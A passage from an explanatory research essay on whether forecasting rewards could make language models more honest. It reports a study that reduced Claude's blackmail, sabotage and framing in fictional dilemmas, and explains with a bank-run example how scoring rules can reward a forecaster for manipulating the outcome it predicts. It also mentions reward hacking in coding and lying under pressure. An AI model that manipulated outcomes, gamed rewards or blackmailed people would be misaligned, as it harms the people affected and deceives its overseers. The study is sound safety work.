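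On the other hand, a forecasting reward is harder to exploit than many coding rewards. A model can write a program that passes its tests without doing what the user wanted, but it can't change the result of an election it is forecasting. This advantage shrinks if questions leak their answers. Højmark and colleagues did not test models trained on forecasts, so it is unclear which habit such training produces.

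Other evidence suggests that good behaviour carries over to more situations when training includes the reasons for it. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They trained copies of the model on different sets of example responses.

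| Training examples | Size (tokens) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same kind, but more of them | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples were the least like the test, since in them the user faced the dilemma and the model had nothing to gain. Yet they worked as well as a dataset 28 times as large that closely resembled the test. The model trained on them also had the best overall result on a separate, broader assessment of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on test-like dilemmas suppressed the tested behaviour but did not reduce misbehaviour on other audits.

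This shows that training on one kind of situation can improve behaviour in a very different one, as training on forecasting would need to do to make a model more honest. But the advice examples contained careful ethical reasoning. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles for it, misbehaviour rose to 19%. A forecasting reward is only a number, with no explanation of why overstating confidence is wrong. In that respect it resembles the examples that showed good behaviour without reasons, which had the smallest effect.

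The comparison is loose because most of these experiments trained the model to imitate written responses, while forecasting studies use rewards. Still, it suggests a developer could, with little extra effort, train a model on forecasts and also on examples in which it explains to a user why it will not claim more certainty than it has.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Even on forecasting questions, a proper scoring rule no longer makes honesty the best strategy if the forecast can affect the event. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that such rules can reward forecasters for manipulating the world. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, worked out how large the problem can be.

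Suppose that publishing a forecast of q makes the probability of the event f(q). The expected Brier loss is then

f(q)(1 − f(q)) + (q − f(q))².

Unlike in the earlier proof, the first term now depends on the report, so a forecaster can lower its loss by making the outcome more certain, even if its forecast becomes less accurate.

Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if a run looks likely. In their example the probability of a run is

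f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

A forecast is honest here if it is still right after people have read it, so that f(q) = q. The forecasts 10%, 60% and 90% meet this condition. The table gives the expected losses calculated from the formula.

| Published forecast of a run | Resulting probability of a run | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
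| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The best-scoring forecast is that a run is certain. It overstates the probability by 5.4 points and makes a run very likely at a bank that would probably have avoided one if the forecast had been 10%. The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% also score equally well, although the 90% forecast would be a disaster for the bank.

Changing the score only partly helps. For Yes/No questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a suitable score can make the error as small as we like, provided we know a limit on how much a forecast can influence the event. But such a score must reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on it might forecast badly where accuracy earns little reward. For questions with three or more possible answers, they prove that no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

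Some events have no honest forecast, because the forecast itself changes the outcome. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, imagine a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid cases exceeds 50%. In their example, an outbreak always happens without distancing and never happens with it. A forecast above 50% therefore prevents the outbreak, and a forecast of 50% or less lets it happen, so every forecast is wrong. The forecaster can avoid this by predicting what will happen with distancing and what will happen without it. But Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores don't reliably reward correct forecasts of this kind, because people observe only the outcome of the policy the government chose, and the forecasts influence that choice.

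Training on past questions removes the incentive to influence events, because the model's answers can't change outcomes that have already happened. Training on live questions can create this incentive, depending on the training method. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a method that adjusts the forecast while treating the outcome as fixed leads towards honest forecasts. Policy gradient methods, which make high-scoring answers more likely, can instead reward the model for influencing the outcome.

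GRPO is a policy gradient method, but its group comparison should weaken this effect. It scores all the forecasts in a group against the same outcome, so an influence that helps them all equally cancels out. The forecasts in *FutureWorld*, which trained on live questions, were also unlikely to affect the events because they came from small research models and covered the following day. The risk would be greater if a developer compared several models whose forecasts were widely read and kept the one with the best record, because that record would include any events the model had helped to bring about.

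When people start to act on a model's forecasts, the model can again influence outcomes, and it again has an incentive to do so if anyone scores those forecasts. A model that had learned to seek a high score would use this opportunity, while one that had learned only to report its best estimate would have no reason to. Training on past questions does not reveal which of these a model has learned. Oesterheld and colleagues likewise warn that a model may pursue a different objective on new predictions, even if training set the right incentives.

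### Has anyone tested the link?

A limited search found no study that trained a model on forecasts and then measured whether it lied less, flattered users less or admitted more of its mistakes. Some related studies use other rewards that don't require a rater to know the truth. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) used peer prediction to reward answers from 8-billion-parameter models, scoring each answer by how well it helped predict other models' answers. This recovered most of the accuracy that training for deception had removed, but the result concerns accuracy, not lying under pressure. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) targets sycophancy directly, using a related method called Bayesian Truth Serum.

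A first test of whether forecasting training affects honesty could compare OpenForecaster-8B with Qwen3-8B, the model it started from, on MASK. This would take little work because both models and 1,000 of the MASK examples are publicly available. If each model lied on about 40% of those examples, the test could detect a difference of around five percentage points. Adding a control model trained on the same questions but rewarded only for accuracy would show whether any change came from the calibration reward.

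MASK does not count an evasive answer as a lie, so a model that has learned to hedge could lie less often by committing itself less often, without telling the truth more often. Researchers would have to report the share of plainly honest answers as well as the share of lies. They would also need tasks like the coding example, in which the model has to say what it did and researchers can check its account against a log.
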